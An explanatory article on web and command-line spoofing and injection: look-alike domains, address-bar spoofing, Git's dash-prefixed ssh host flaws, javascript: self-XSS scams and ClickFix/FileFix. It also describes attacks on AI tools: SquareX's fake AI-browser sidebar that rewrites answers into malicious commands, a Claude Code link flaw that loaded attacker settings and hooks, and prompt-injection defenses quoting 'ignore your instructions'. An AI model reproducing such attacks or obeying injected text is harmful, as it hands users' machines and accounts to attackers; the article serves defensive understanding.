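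Mozilla decided against the change. A year later, Krebs on Security (2018) tried an all-Cyrillic copy of `ca.com`, the address of a software company. Chrome, Safari and recent Microsoft browsers converted it to `xn--80a7a.com`, while Firefox showed the look-alike. Mozilla told Krebs on Security that its limits on mixing scripts had solved almost all such problems, and that Firefox also used Safe Browsing, Google's service for warning people about known dangerous sites. The Chromium developer had already pointed out that relying on Safe Browsing has a drawback, because someone can register a name and use it against a particular person within hours.

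Firefox still showed Zheng's forgery in August 2024, when a user complained in Mozilla's *network.IDN_show_punycode stopped working* that the setting for always showing encoded names no longer worked. Mozilla restored the setting, and one of its developers also announced a fix for the Cyrillic look-alikes. The code of Firefox 147, from 2026, contains a test much like Chrome's, and a setting can switch it on or off. Debian's *nsIDNService.cpp*, a copy of that code, lists 28 Cyrillic letters that people could mistake for Latin ones. Mozilla had come to accept some of the unequal treatment that Markham disliked.

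### The checks in current browsers

Chrome decides separately for each part of a name between the dots. Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome* sets out the rules, and a name appears in its own script only if it passes all of them. The main ones are these:

1. Every character must be valid and suitable for use in names. Invisible characters fail, and so do characters in unusual positions.
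2. Latin, Cyrillic and Greek must not be mixed. Basic Latin letters may appear with Chinese, Japanese or Korean.
3. All digits must come from the same numbering system, and a name cannot consist only of digits and letters that look like digits.
4. A name made up entirely of look-alike letters from another script fails, unless the ending suits that script.
5. The name must not match a well-known site once Chrome has removed accents and replaced each character with a standard look-alike.

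Under the fifth rule, Chrome reduces `googlé.com` to what Unicode calls a skeleton, `google.com`. Because the skeleton matches a name on Chrome's list of top sites, Chrome shows the encoded form of the original address. This is close to the comparison that Gabrilovich and Gontmakher suggested in 2002. Mozilla had dismissed comparing a name with every other domain as impossible, but Chrome compares it only with the top sites.

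Chrome also uses skeletons when deciding whether to open a page. If a name has the same skeleton as one of the top 500 domains, or as a site the person has recently used, Chrome can block the page and show a full-screen warning. Sites the person visits often are exempt, as are safe redirects. Because Chrome checks recently used sites, customers of a small bank outside the top 500 can still get a warning about a copy of its site. This check doesn't help new customers, who don't yet have the bank's site in their browsing history.

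Firefox's rules produce similar results but include more exceptions for particular places. Firefox shows the Icelandic letters þ and ð only under `.is` and `.fo`, the endings for Iceland and the Faroe Islands. It shows ə only under Azerbaijan's `.az`, and the raised dot used in Catalan only under `.cat`. It skips the new Cyrillic test under eight endings, including `.ru`, `.ua` and `.bg`. Under other endings, a name passes the test if it has at least one Cyrillic letter with no Latin look-alike.

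An address can also be safe to display on one computer and misleading on another because their fonts differ. Firefox's code tests for seven Thai letters only on Linux, since people are unlikely to confuse them with Latin letters on other systems. It blocks five other characters only on Macs, because of a font problem there.

### What the checks cost and what they miss

When a browser shows a domain name in encoded form, the site still opens and only the address bar changes. But the owner of a Russian bookshop gains little from a Russian name if customers see `xn--` followed by a jumble of letters, which is also what they see when a browser flags a name as possible fraud.

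Some rules affect very few legitimate names. When Chromium stopped allowing Latin to mix with most other scripts, its developers explained that the change would have no practical effect on the major registries, which already refused such names. According to the notes for the change, it mainly protected people from registries with laxer rules. Rules about whole scripts affect more legitimate names, because real words can consist entirely of look-alike letters. Firefox shows an Icelandic company's `.com` name in encoded form if it contains þ, even if the company is honest.

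Turkish has an i without a dot, so a copy of `mozilla.com` with that letter differs from the original by a single dot. A Mozilla developer saw no general way to catch such copies without also affecting legitimate names in Turkish and related languages. Chrome's warning page can also appear for look-alikes that companies have registered themselves so that fraudsters can't. Chromium advises these companies to redirect the look-alike to their main domain, which stops the warning.

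The checks still let many look-alike names through. In *Assessing Browser-level Defense against IDN-based Phishing*, Hu, Jan and colleagues (2021) found ways past every browser they tested. Of the 1,855 registered look-alike names they collected, Chrome showed 64.1% in encoded form, Safari 9.7% and Firefox 6.1%. All three browsers have changed since, so these figures do not describe current versions. Newer versions are not always stricter, though. Chrome had reversed some of its rules and allowed certain look-alikes again. Names that got past the browsers' checks were still highly deceptive when Hu and colleagues tested them on people.

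### When the address bar shows the wrong address

With a homograph, the address bar shows the page's actual domain name, but the person mistakes it for another. In address-bar spoofing, the browser shows a misleading address, so the person might read every character correctly and still be wrong about which page is open. Only the browser's maker can fix this, because the address bar is what a careful person would check.

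In one simple case, a website could use links containing JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, to put a false address in the address bar of Firefox Focus, Mozilla's privacy browser for iPhones. James Lee reported the flaw, and Mozilla rated its impact as high and fixed it on 3 September 2024 (Mozilla, 2024).

The browser may also have the right address but display it badly. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-11695* (2024), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, reports that until Firefox 133, an address with Arabic letters and blank characters could hide a page's true origin. Arabic runs from right to left and most of an address from left to right, so a browser that displays both on one line has to arrange the pieces in order. NIST's *CVE-2025-3029* records a similar flaw involving certain Unicode characters, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 137. Both flaws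 survived years of work on homographs because they affected how the whole address was displayed, which checks on the letters of a domain name do not cover.

Firefox shows the domain in a stronger colour than the rest of the address to make it easier to read. For one name that mixed Cyrillic and Latin, it counted the letters in the original form but highlighted that many characters at the end of the much longer encoded form, so most of the domain stayed in the weaker colour. The report to Mozilla rated the bug low severity, and Mozilla has since fixed it.

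### How well people read addresses

Highlighting the domain seems a sensible way to draw attention to the most important part of an address. Lin, Greenberg and colleagues (2011) tested it on 22 people in *Does Domain Highlighting Help People Identify Phishing Sites?* Each person judged whether 16 web pages, of the kind that fraudsters often imitate, were legitimate. In the first round, people could use any evidence. In the second, the researchers told them to look at the address bar.

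The participants fell into three types according to how they judged a page. Highlighting the domain helped one type somewhat and the others much less. It helps only people who look at the domain and know which one to expect, and people who judge a page by its logo and layout do neither. The sample was small, and the second round was easier than real life because participants were reminded to check the address. The researchers concluded that highlighting has some benefit but cannot be the only protection.

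*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports a large field experiment on the ordinary behaviour of Chrome users. At the time, Chrome displayed a company's name beside the address if a certificate authority had verified the company's legal identity. The researchers hid the name from some users and compared their behaviour with that of users who still saw it. Most measures did not change. If people had been relying on the name, some of them should have hesitated to log in when it was missing.

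The same researchers then ran three surveys about login pages that tested 14 variations in how browsers display company names and addresses. None of the variations significantly improved people's understanding of whose page it was or how secure it was. This is stronger evidence against small changes to the address bar than the 2011 experiment alone, because it covers both what people did and what they understood. It doesn't rule out that a very different design could help. Chrome moved the company name out of the address bar later in 2019.

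In 2020, researchers tested how well people could read web addresses when they were paying attention, rather than whether they usually checked them. They asked participants to work out whose site each address led to. Participants were right for 93% of real addresses from common services, but only 40% of deliberately obscured ones. They used many strategies to pick out the part that identifies the site, and these worked on addresses that followed a familiar pattern.

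The 93% may explain why people trust their reading of addresses. Nearly every address they see is genuine, so a rough method such as looking for a familiar brand name almost always gives the right answer. It fails when a fraudster puts the brand name somewhere else in the address. Teaching people to find the host would help with that, but not with Zheng's forgery, where the host looked exactly right.

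### A fake sidebar that takes instructions

In many AI browsers, people also have to recognise the real sidebar, a panel next to the page where they type requests to an assistant. In October 2025 the browser-security company SquareX showed that a malicious browser extension could draw a copy of the sidebar over the page, so that the person typed into the copy instead. SquareX tried this on Perplexity's Comet and then on OpenAI's Atlas.

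The extension needed only permissions that many ordinary extensions request, such as access to the pages a person visits. The fake sidebar could pass most questions to a real language model, so its answers seemed normal, but it changed the answers to certain requests. For example, someone who asked how to install a program could receive a command that gave the attacker control of the computer. In other demonstrations, the sidebar led people to a fake cryptocurrency site or got them to grant access to their email.

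SquareX, which sells protection against such attacks, showed that this one was possible but did not report that criminals were using it. The attack works only if the person first installs a malicious extension, which could do considerable harm even without a fake sidebar. The sidebar adds credibility, because people who would be wary of a command on an unknown website may follow it when it seems to come from the assistant they chose.

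The real address bar could be correct throughout. The person was on the page it named, but was deceived about who received the request and who wrote the reply. A sidebar has no equivalent of a domain name to check. It has a logo, some colours and a text box, all of which software can copy. Browsers keep web pages from drawing over the address bar, but a page or an extension could draw something that looks much like a sidebar.

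### When it is worth looking

Checking the address is still worthwhile because it takes only a second or two and catches careless copies, unfamiliar domains and encoded names that the browser has already flagged as suspicious. It works best when the person knows the exact name to expect and can find the host within the address. It cannot distinguish two names that look identical in the browser's font, and it doesn't help when the browser shows the wrong address.

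Software detects look-alike domain names better than people do because it compares characters instead of shapes. A password manager that stored a login for Apple will not fill it in on Zheng's site, which warns anyone who notices the empty field. Passkeys go further by replacing the password with a cryptographic check tied to the site's real name, so the person has nothing to type. An agent can also compare characters, provided it normalises them consistently. Zheng advised people without such tools to type important addresses themselves or find the site through a search engine.

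These defenses all protect a person who is logging in, because a stored login is tied to a particular site and the software can check for that site. A request typed into an assistant isn't tied to a site, so a password manager has nothing to compare if the sidebar is fake. Once the person presses Enter, whoever made the fake sidebar has the instruction.

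## Shell injection and addresses read as program options

Unlike a fake sidebar, which works by deceiving the person, a command line can run a stranger's command even when someone types a genuine address and reads it correctly. This happens when one program passes text to another that interprets it differently. Two well-documented cases involve Git, a tool that programmers use to share code, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Their developers fixed the two flaws in different ways.

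### How a shell reads a line

When someone types `cat -n notes.txt`, the shell splits the line at the spaces. The first word names the program to start, here `cat`, which prints the contents of files. The shell passes the other two words to `cat` as arguments, and `cat` interprets them. Most command-line programs on Mac and Linux follow the convention that an argument starting with a dash is an option, a setting for that one run. The option `-n` makes `cat` number the lines. The last argument, `notes.txt`, is data.

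Some characters have a special meaning to the shell. A semicolon ends one command and starts another. An ampersand does the same, except that the first command keeps running in the background. If a person has a file called `Q&A.txt` and types `cat Q&A.txt`, the shell tries to print a file called `Q` and run a program called `A.txt`. Probably neither exists, so the person gets two puzzling error messages.

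This becomes dangerous when a program builds the line. Suppose a website lets visitors view files by joining the word `cat` to the file name they supply and passing the result to a shell. A visitor can put a second command inside the file name, and the shell will run it with the website's permissions. This is called shell injection, and it has the same cause as SQL injection.

One fix is escaping, which marks special characters so that the shell treats them as ordinary text. In `cat 'Q&A.txt'`, the quotation marks do this for the ampersand. The program must also handle a file called `Anna's notes`, where the apostrophe would end the quoted part too early. Escaping rules differ between shells, so text escaped correctly for one can still cause problems in another.

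Starting a program without the shell is usually safer. An operating system lets one program start another directly and pass the arguments as a list, in this case `cat` and `Q&A.txt`. Nothing then splits the items or looks for ampersands in them.

Programmers have known about shell injection for decades, but it still turns up in new software. On Linux, Claude Code reads the user's preferred terminal program from a variable called `TERMINAL`. According to *CVE-2026-35020 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database, Claude Code let a shell interpret the variable's value, including any special characters. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Claude Code & Agent SDK OS Command Injection* rates the flaw critical and lists versions up to 2.1.91 as affected. An attacker would first need a way to set the variable on the user's computer, which limits who could exploit the flaw.

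In an earlier flaw, Claude Code built a command from a project's Git configuration, which may come from whoever supplied the project. According to GitLab's advisory database, version 1.0.105 stopped running commands built from untrusted configuration and began to validate and escape its inputs.

### What an argument list leaves open

An argument list keeps the items separate but doesn't record what each one is for. Suppose a program runs `cat` without a shell to print a file named `-n`, and passes the file name as an argument. The name arrives intact, but because it starts with a dash, `cat` treats it as the line-numbering option and waits for input to number.

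In option injection, the sender means an item as data, but the receiving program reads it as an option and acts on that reading. Shell escaping can't prevent this, because the dash that marks an option has no special meaning to the shell.

The possible harm depends on the receiving program's options. With `cat`, the worst outcome is text with unexpected line numbers. Other programs have options that overwrite files or start further programs. One of these is `ssh`, which opens an encrypted connection to another computer and runs commands there.

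### The Git flaw of 2017

Git keeps the history of a project's files in a repository, and `git clone` followed by an address copies a repository from another machine. If the address begins with `ssh://`, Git starts ssh to make the connection. *connect* (Hamano, 2017), the note Git's maintainer attached to the repair, describes how Git does this. Git splits the address into host, port and path, then builds an argument list. For `ssh://example.org:22/project`, the list contains `ssh`, the option `-p` with the port number `22`, the host `example.org`, and the command to run on the other machine.

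Git passed the host to ssh as a separate argument, as good practice requires, but did not check how the host began. If it started with a dash, ssh parsed it as an option instead of a machine name.

Apache Subversion's *Arbitrary code execution on clients through malicious svn+ssh URLs* explains that the ssh option ProxyCommand names a command for ssh to run on the user's own computer before connecting. It is meant to start a proxy, a program that relays the connection. An attacker could write an address whose host part was really this option, and anyone who tried to clone from it would run a program of the attacker's choice. The flaw is listed as CVE-2017-1000117.

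Git correctly treated the string as an address. The mistake came a step later and affected only part of the string, so better rules for telling addresses from queries or commands would not have prevented it.

Security researcher Joern Schneeweisz came across the problem in May 2017 in Git LFS, a Git extension for large files. Schneeweisz's account, Recurity Labs' *Compromise On Checkout* (2017), calls the flaw "shockingly simple". Schneeweisz later tested GitLab's software and found that importing a project from such an address ran a command on the GitLab server. The fault was in `git clone` itself.

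The trick dates back to at least 2004. The Japanese blog post *gitなどのSCMのssh URL処理の脆弱性* (boscono, 2017) quotes a vulnerability entry from that year about Apple's browser Safari. Safari passed ssh addresses to the ssh program, and a web page could use the same ProxyCommand option to run code. The programmers who later wrote Git and its extensions repeated the mistake, perhaps because each was thinking about how to parse an address and not about how ssh parses its arguments.

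### Addresses that nobody typed

An address that contains a program option might well look odd, and Schneeweisz acknowledged that it could be tricky to persuade anyone to clone from one. But Git also opens addresses that the person never sees. A project can include other projects, called submodules, and list their addresses in a file named `.gitmodules`. Someone who clones the project along with its submodules types one ordinary address, and Git reads the others from the file.

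Subversion and Mercurial, two other version-control tools, had similar flaws. Recurity Labs considered Subversion's the worst because the program follows redirects. A user could give it a normal `http://` address, and the server could reply that the project had moved to an address that used ssh, so checking the first address would not have protected the user.

The Apache Subversion project says a malicious address could also come from a malicious server, a malicious proxy on the way to the server, or another user who had added the address to a project on an honest server. Subversion passed addresses from all these sources to ssh just as if the user had typed them. The Subversion project rated the flaw 9.9 out of 10 for severity.

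### Rejecting the leading dash

Hamano repaired the main flaw in Git with a two-line check. If the host begins with a dash, Git stops and reports that it has blocked a "strange hostname". Hamano (2017), in *Git v2.14.1, v2.13.5, and others*, announced the repair on 10 August, in coordination with Subversion and Mercurial, and released it for eight versions of Git at once. Hamano noted that forbidding hostnames that begin with a dash should not affect any real use.

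The developers then looked for other values that could cause the same trouble. A user can tell Git to make some connections through a separate proxy program, and Git passes that program the host and port from the address. Jeff King, a developer at GitHub, pointed out in *connect* (King, 2017) that it was unclear how such a program would handle a host that begins with dashes. It might fail, do something dangerous, or even do something useful, though he thought the last unlikely. Git now rejects such a host before starting the program.

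Repository paths had a similar problem. Git already escaped the path for the shell, so a path such as `-repo.git` would arrive as a single argument, but the program at the other end would still read it as a set of options. King made Git reject such paths too, even though they were more likely to produce an error than an attack. A user who has a repository with that name can give its full path, which begins with a slash.

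King put the test for a leading dash into one shared function so that other parts of Git could use it. According to the note for King's change, some systems might need more complex logic. Many Windows programs, for example, mark their options with a slash, so a check for dashes would miss those options.

### Marking the end of the options

Many programs accept the argument `--` to mean that no more options follow. For example, `cat -- -n` prints the file called `-n`. Unlike a ban on leading dashes, this marker lets people keep such names.

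Subversion adopted both repairs. It now puts `--` before the host when it starts ssh, and it checks that the host contains only letters, digits and seven permitted punctuation marks. A host can't start with a dash, although it may contain dashes later.

The order of the steps in this check matters because an address can contain encoded characters, and a check on the encoded form might miss a dash that appears only after decoding. Subversion's repaired code decodes the host once, checks the result, and passes on that same string. The earlier code decoded the host just before adding it to the argument list.

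The `--` marker alone would not have protected everyone. OpenSSH, the usual ssh program on Unix-like systems, stops reading options at the marker, but Subversion's Windows users mostly had PuTTY, which kept reading them. Apache Subversion told those who could not upgrade to turn off ssh addresses. It also advised people who had set up their own connection programs to check them, since Subversion could not guarantee how another program would handle an unusual host.

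### The second Git flaw

On 23 September 2018, joernchen reported another flaw of the same kind. GitHub's *Git Submodule Vulnerability Announced* explains that this time the program receiving the address was Git itself. Git fetches a submodule by running a second copy of `git clone` with the submodule's address. The 2017 check examined the host within an ssh address, but if the whole address began with a dash, the second copy of Git treated it as an option before looking for a host.

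King (2018), in *submodule--helper*, first added `--` before the address. That fixed the reported flaw but covered only one route through the code. There might be others, and a programmer could easily add one later without the `--`. So King also banned submodule addresses that begin with a dash, after considering the three things such an address could mean and finding that none was likely to work anyway. Someone with a local folder called `-upstream` can still write `./-upstream`, which refers to the same folder.

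Each program that receives the value needs its own `--` marker. With the marker in place for a submodule's path, `git clone` accepted a folder called `-sub`, but a later step passed that name to `cd`, the command for changing folders, which reported an "Illegal option". King banned submodule paths that start with a dash as well, but described the ban as temporary, because people might have a real use for them if somebody made them work.

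JGit and libgit2, two other programs that read Git repositories, did not have the 2018 flaw because they fetch submodules with a function call instead of starting a separate command. The function has a fixed place for the address and never checks it for options, much as a parameterised query has a fixed place for a value. GitHub searched every repository it hosted and found no sign that anyone had used the flaw.

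### A setting inside a prompt

Links that start with `claude-cli://` open Claude Code on the user's computer and can put a prompt in its input box. Because of the flaw in versions before 2.1.118, such a link could run a command before the user could read the prompt. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a link never executes anything by itself, and nothing reaches the model until the user presses Enter.

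NeuralTrust's *The Claude Code RCE* describes the cause. ("RCE" stands for remote code execution, which lets an outsider run programs on someone's computer.) When a user clicked a link, the operating system started Claude Code with the option `--prefill`, followed by the link's text as the next item. Because `--prefill` takes a value, Claude Code's main parser correctly treated the next item as text for the input box, whatever it contained.

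But Claude Code needed some of its settings before the main parser started, so a separate function first searched the argument list for any item that began with `--settings=`, ignoring the arguments before it. If the link's text began with those characters, this function loaded the rest of the text as settings.

| Item in the list | Main parser | Early parser |
|---|---|---|
| `claude` | The program's name | Not a setting, so it moves on |
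| `--prefill` | An option that takes the next item as its value | Not a setting, so it moves on |
| The link's text, if it begins with the name of the settings option | Text for the input box | Settings to load now |

The settings could include hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments, such as the start of a session. Users normally write their own hooks, but one from a malicious link would run as soon as the session opened.

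As a further safeguard, Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there. But a link can name the project to open, and if the user had already trusted that project, Claude Code did not ask again, so one click on the link was enough for the attack to work. The user's earlier decision was about the project's files, not the link, but Claude Code applied it to both.

The language model played no part in this flaw, which could also have occurred in a text editor that opens from links. Asking people to read a prompt before they send it protects them only if the text has no effect until they send it, and here the text had already taken effect as a setting.

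joernchen found the flaw by reading the source code and published it in May 2026. Anthropic had already released the repaired version on 23 April. ClaudeKit's *Claude Code 2.1.118* (2026), a summary of the release, lists a long series of new features and fixes but doesn't mention this one. Software makers often keep quiet about a security fix until people have had time to install it, though this also gives users less reason to hurry. The security company Aikido lists all versions up to 2.1.117 as affected.

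In the repaired version, the early parser distinguishes options from their values, so it no longer looks for settings inside the text for the input box. NeuralTrust sensibly recommends that developers parse arguments with an established library instead of searching the list by hand. However, Claude Code's main parser was already reading the list correctly, and the problem came from a second parser that followed simpler rules.

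### Which repair would have stopped which mistake

None of these repairs would have stopped all three mistakes.

| Repair | The file `Q&A.txt` | The Git address of 2017 | The Claude Code link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escaping for the shell | Yes | No, because a dash means nothing to the shell | No |
| Argument list without a shell | Yes | No, Git already used one | No, the flaw was in reading the list |
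| Rejecting values that begin with a dash | No | Yes, at almost no cost | Yes, but it would also reject some honest prompts |
| End-of-options marker | No | Yes with OpenSSH, no with PuTTY | No, the early parser looked at every item |
| One parser that knows each item's role | No | No, ssh had parsed its list correctly | Yes |

Rejecting a leading dash works for host names because real ones don't begin that way, but a programmer might paste a prompt that starts with a dashed list or begin a question about an option with its name. Anthropic could have made the link handler refuse such prompts, but that would have annoyed legitimate users and left the flaw in the early parser.

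Another possible fix was to send `--prefill=` and the text as one item. The early parser would have skipped that item because it began with `--prefill`. This fix would have depended on how the parser searched, so a later change to the search could have brought the flaw back.

In Git's case, ssh followed its own rules correctly, so a better parser in ssh would not have helped. The string was meant to be a host, but ssh parsed it as an option because it began with a dash. The fix had to go where Git passed the string to ssh.

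### What carries over to ordinary language

Escaping works because a shell's special characters form a short, fixed list. Once a programmer has quoted an ampersand correctly, that shell will never treat it as the end of a command. Ordinary language has no such list, because any sentence can express an instruction. Putting a customer's email in quotation marks probably makes a language model less likely to follow a request inside it, but the model still might.

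Rejecting suspicious values has the same difficulty when the value is free text. A filter could block emails that contain the phrase "ignore your instructions", but it would also block a security team's emails that quote the phrase, and an attacker could rephrase or translate the request. Checking for a leading dash worked because every dangerous host had to have one and no real host needed it, but no phrase distinguishes malicious emails from legitimate ones in this way.

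The method does carry over to narrow values. If an assistant needs a host name, a date or an order number from an email, ordinary code can check the value the model extracts, as Subversion checks a host, and reject anything in the wrong format. The check can't show that the value is trustworthy, because an attacker can still supply the name of a real but malicious site, just as a malicious project can list a well-formed address for a submodule.

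The end-of-options marker is roughly like the labels that show a model where outside text begins and ends. The software can remove copies of these labels from the outside text so that an attacker can't end the section early. But `--` protects a user only if the receiving program follows it, and PuTTY did not. A language model is less predictable than either ssh program, since it may follow the labels in one conversation and ignore them in the next.

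Keeping track of each item's role carries over best, as long as ordinary software does it outside the model. The program around a model can take settings and permissions only from places the user controls, and not from a prompt, a web page or the model's answer. It can also have the model fill in separate fields to use a tool. To clone a repository, for example, the model supplies the address in one field, and the program checks the address and starts Git with an argument list. If the model writes a complete shell command instead, the program can't reliably distinguish the parts that came from the user's request from those that came from a page the model has read.

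The model receives these separate fields joined into one sequence of text again. Anthropic's fix ensures that a link's text reaches the input box only as a prompt. If the user then presses Enter without reading it carefully, the model receives a stranger's request as if the user had written it. Claude Code's permission rules still apply, as they do to any other prompt.

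## Address bars that run code: javascript: addresses and Windows File Explorer

Browsers accepted commands in an input field long before Claude Code existed, because one kind of address is really a program. If someone types `javascript:` followed by code into the address bar, the browser runs the code in the open page. MDN's *javascript*, an entry in a reference work for web developers, calls such addresses "fake navigation targets". If the code produces text, the browser displays it as a new page. Otherwise the old page stays open, with any changes the code made.

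A javascript: address is both a valid address and an instruction, because the browser runs the code it contains. The address is valid whether that code is harmless or malicious.

### Bookmarklets and the page's authority

The main legitimate use is the bookmarklet, a bookmark that stores code instead of a location. Clicking one might enlarge the text of the open page. In Mozilla's *Copying javascript*, Jesse Ruderman describes writing bookmarklets by typing code into the address bar and copying it as a backup before running it. Peter Kasting of Chrome used the address bar for quick tests, such as checking whether people could select the text in a pop-up message.

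Code that runs this way can do anything the page's own scripts can do. On a social network where the user has signed in, it can read private messages and post under the user's name. The same-origin policy doesn't prevent this, because the browser treats the code as part of the page. Security engineers call it cross-site scripting, or XSS, when an outsider gets code to run inside somebody else's site, and self-XSS when the victim puts the code there.

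### Scams that asked people to paste

Scammers on Facebook told people to paste code into the address bar, sometimes promising secret features. Some of these scams were worms, which spread from each victim to the victim's friends.

Some victims didn't know they were using the address bar. *Please disallow "javascript:" URLs in browser address bars* (Hutchison, 2010) describes a scam that promised a riddle and gave only a series of keys to press. The keys copied the code, moved to the address bar, pasted it and ran it. Hutchison thought most people would take this for a magic sequence that unlocked the riddle. Advice about what to paste into the address bar would not have helped them.

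Mozilla's developers realized early on that users who clicked a blocked link and saw nothing happen might paste it into the address bar. In Mozilla's report *Warn when entering chrome:, javascript:, and data*, Josh Aas raised this concern about a plan to block links from other programs to Firefox's internal `chrome:` addresses. The report proposed a warning for such cases, but Mozilla eventually decided against it.

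### Firefox blocks typed code too

By 2011, Internet Explorer 9 and Chrome were removing the `javascript:` prefix from pasted text. Mozilla's *Disallow javascript* records a stricter fix for Firefox 6. The browser still ran code from the address bar, but in an empty environment with no access to the open page. This broke nearly everything people used the feature for, though a sum such as `javascript:1+1` still worked.

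Gavin Sharp, who wrote the repair, acknowledged that the choice was subjective. Blocking only pasted code would make the scams less successful, and blocking typed code too would reduce their success further, but it was impossible to say by how much in either case. The stricter rule also definitely inconvenienced a minority of users. Web developers lost a quick way to test pages, and people who started bookmarklets by typing a keyword could no longer run them by pressing Enter. Another developer expected the change to break instructions on websites, including a popular way to unlock all the levels in the game Angry Birds.

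Firefox blocked typed code without explanation. Kasting retyped his test several times, suspecting a typing mistake, before he realised it would never work. In Mozilla's *Strip "javascript:" on paste instead of disallowing javascript*, he urged Mozilla to follow Chrome, where a user who pastes code sees the prefix disappear before pressing Enter. Mozilla made the change in Firefox 33, partly because its developers wanted to remove the code that created the empty environment.

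### The same string, typed or pasted

Under this rule, the browser treats identical text differently depending on whether the user typed or pasted it. It runs `javascript:1+1` if the user types it, but if the user pastes it, the browser leaves only `1+1` in the box, and pressing Enter normally searches for that. People who write code in the address bar often type it, while the scams depended on pasting, since few people would type out a long program for a stranger. The browser could not have separated the two by content, because a developer's test and a scammer's code can look alike.

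Kasting pointed out that a browser can't always tell typed text from pasted text, because people paste something and then edit it. Chrome avoids the problem by changing the text when the user pastes it, so it doesn't have to keep a record of the paste.

Chromium 139 still works this way. According to Chromium's *omnibox_text_util.cc* (2025), the browser removes `javascript:` prefixes from the start of pasted text, including repeated ones, but leaves the word alone elsewhere, such as in the query string of an ordinary address. Mozilla's similar test for Firefox leaves pasted `data:` addresses, which contain a small page within the address, unchanged. Firefox can open these without giving them access to the previously open page.

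Chromium also repairs pasted text. Email programs often break a long address across two lines. According to Chromium's *omnibox_text_util.h* (2025), pasted text with line breaks but no other spaces may well be a broken address, so Chromium joins the pieces. Text with other spaces is more likely a search, such as a street address, so Chromium replaces each line break with a space.

### Missed prefixes and other ways in

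The filter works only if it recognises every string that the browser would run. In 2017, a report to Mozilla showed that invisible characters could hide the prefix from Firefox's filter while the browser still ran the code. Mozilla's *Self-XSS protection bypass with tab characters* describes a second such gap, which Mozilla closed in Firefox 59. This mismatch between filter and browser resembles the one between Claude Code's two parsers.

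Gijs Kruitbosch, who wrote the 2014 change, had worried about this. When a reviewer suggested searching the text for a fixed pattern, Kruitbosch answered that unusual characters might keep the text from matching the pattern and still leave an address that the browser would run. He preferred to use the browser's own parser to determine the kind of address.

Text can also get into a browser without an ordinary paste. On Linux, users could middle-click the New Tab button to open whatever they had copied, and Chromium's *Sanitize middle-click paste on New Tab button* added the missing filter there. A year later, Chromium's *Strip JavaScript schemas on Linux text drop* (2017) did the same for text dragged onto the address bar. Mozilla had to consider dragged links in Firefox too. In Mozilla's *Strip "javascript:" scheme when pasting/dropping into the address bar*, a user reported that Firefox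 for Android had no such filter, years after the desktop version got one. A rule based on how text arrives needs a check for each route, and programmers can easily forget one when they add a feature.

### When a scammer gets the user to type

A scammer can ask the victim to type the "javascript:" prefix and paste only the rest. A Mozilla developer thought this "doesn't seem like a far stretch", because people were already willing to paste gibberish into the address bar. Some scammers tried to get people to type just the first letter and paste the rest. Internet Explorer 11 countered this by checking the box's entire contents after every paste, but a user could still paste the text first and then add the missing letter.

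Mozilla considered copying that check. The reviewer, Dão Gottwald, saw little point in it, because people could still paste the code into Firefox first and then type the prefix in front. Kruitbosch's next version left pasted text unchanged if the box already had something before the cursor.

Defenders of Chrome's rule said that such scams had never spread widely. An opponent replied with a simple model in which a worm keeps growing if each victim passes it on to more than one other person on average. The share of people who fall for it must therefore be greater than one divided by the number of friends each person has.

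Suppose everyone has 200 friends, which puts the threshold at 0.5%. If 2% of people follow the instructions, each victim leads to four more and the worm spreads quickly. If an extra typing step cuts the share to 0.4%, each victim leads to only 0.8 more and the worm dies out. But at that rate, a scammer who sends the instructions directly to 10,000 people still gets 40 victims. The opponent did not want Firefox to settle for "just below the threshold of wormability".

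The end of the worms doesn't prove that the rule protects individuals. Facebook had also become better at detecting worms by then, and some users had learned to be careful, so nobody could tell how much of the decline was due to the browsers. The Chrome side answered that Firefox's stricter rule can't have been decisive either, because most people used other browsers and the worms had declined anyway. That seems right, and it makes the stricter rule's drawbacks hard to justify. But it doesn't show how many people a patient scammer could still persuade to type "javascript:" themselves.

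### File Explorer opens folders and starts programs

The address bar in File Explorer, the Windows file browser, also accepts both addresses and commands. A user can type a folder's path to open the folder, or type `notepad` to start the Notepad text editor. The Run dialog, a small box that opens with a keyboard shortcut, accepts both too.

Criminals first made wide use of the Run dialog. In the technique known as ClickFix, a web page shows a fake error message or a fake test to check that the visitor is human. When the visitor clicks a button, the page silently copies a command to the clipboard, then shows instructions for pasting and running it. *Think before you ClickFix* (2025) dates the first cases Microsoft saw to between March and June 2024. The early cases directed people to Windows Terminal or PowerShell, two programs for entering commands. Microsoft suggests that criminals switched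 to the Run dialog because Terminal warns users who paste several lines at once.

On 23 June 2025, a security researcher known as mr.d0x published a variation called FileFix. Check Point's *FileFix* explains that the web page opens a genuine File Explorer window and asks the visitor to paste a file path into its address bar. The clipboard contains a disguised command instead, which File Explorer runs when the visitor presses Enter. Starting programs is one of the address bar's intended functions, so the attack doesn't rely on a flaw in the parser. The visitor mistakes the text for a location because both the instructions and the window suggest one. Kaspersky's *FileFix* notes that using File Explorer doesn't seem unusual to people, whereas Microsoft thinks most targets of ClickFix don't know what the Run dialog does.

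Check Point found a known criminal group testing FileFix on 6 July, less than two weeks after mr.d0x published it. The group's first version ran only a harmless command. Acronis, another security company, later found a campaign that used FileFix to install hidden malicious programs. Infosecurity Magazine's *FileFix Campaign Using Steganography and Multistage Payloads* called the campaign a rare case outside the laboratory.

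### The scale of paste-based attacks

ClickFix itself is common. Microsoft reported in August 2025 that campaigns were targeting thousands of devices every day. Earlier that year, it had seen users run the command on thousands of devices a month, even though security software was active. Criminals could rent kits to make the fake pages for $200 to $1,500 a month.

The security company ESET counted about six times as many ClickFix attacks in the first half of 2025 as in the previous six months, a 517% increase, according to The Hacker News' *New FileFix Method Emerges as a Threat* (2025). *As ClickFix Continues to Surge* (Joseph and Andrews, 2025) cites Microsoft's annual report for 2025, which attributes 47% of initial access attacks, those that first get an intruder into a system, to ClickFix. These figures count different things and come from companies that sell protection, but both suggest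 a large problem. Neither includes a separate number for FileFix, which may still be a small part of it.

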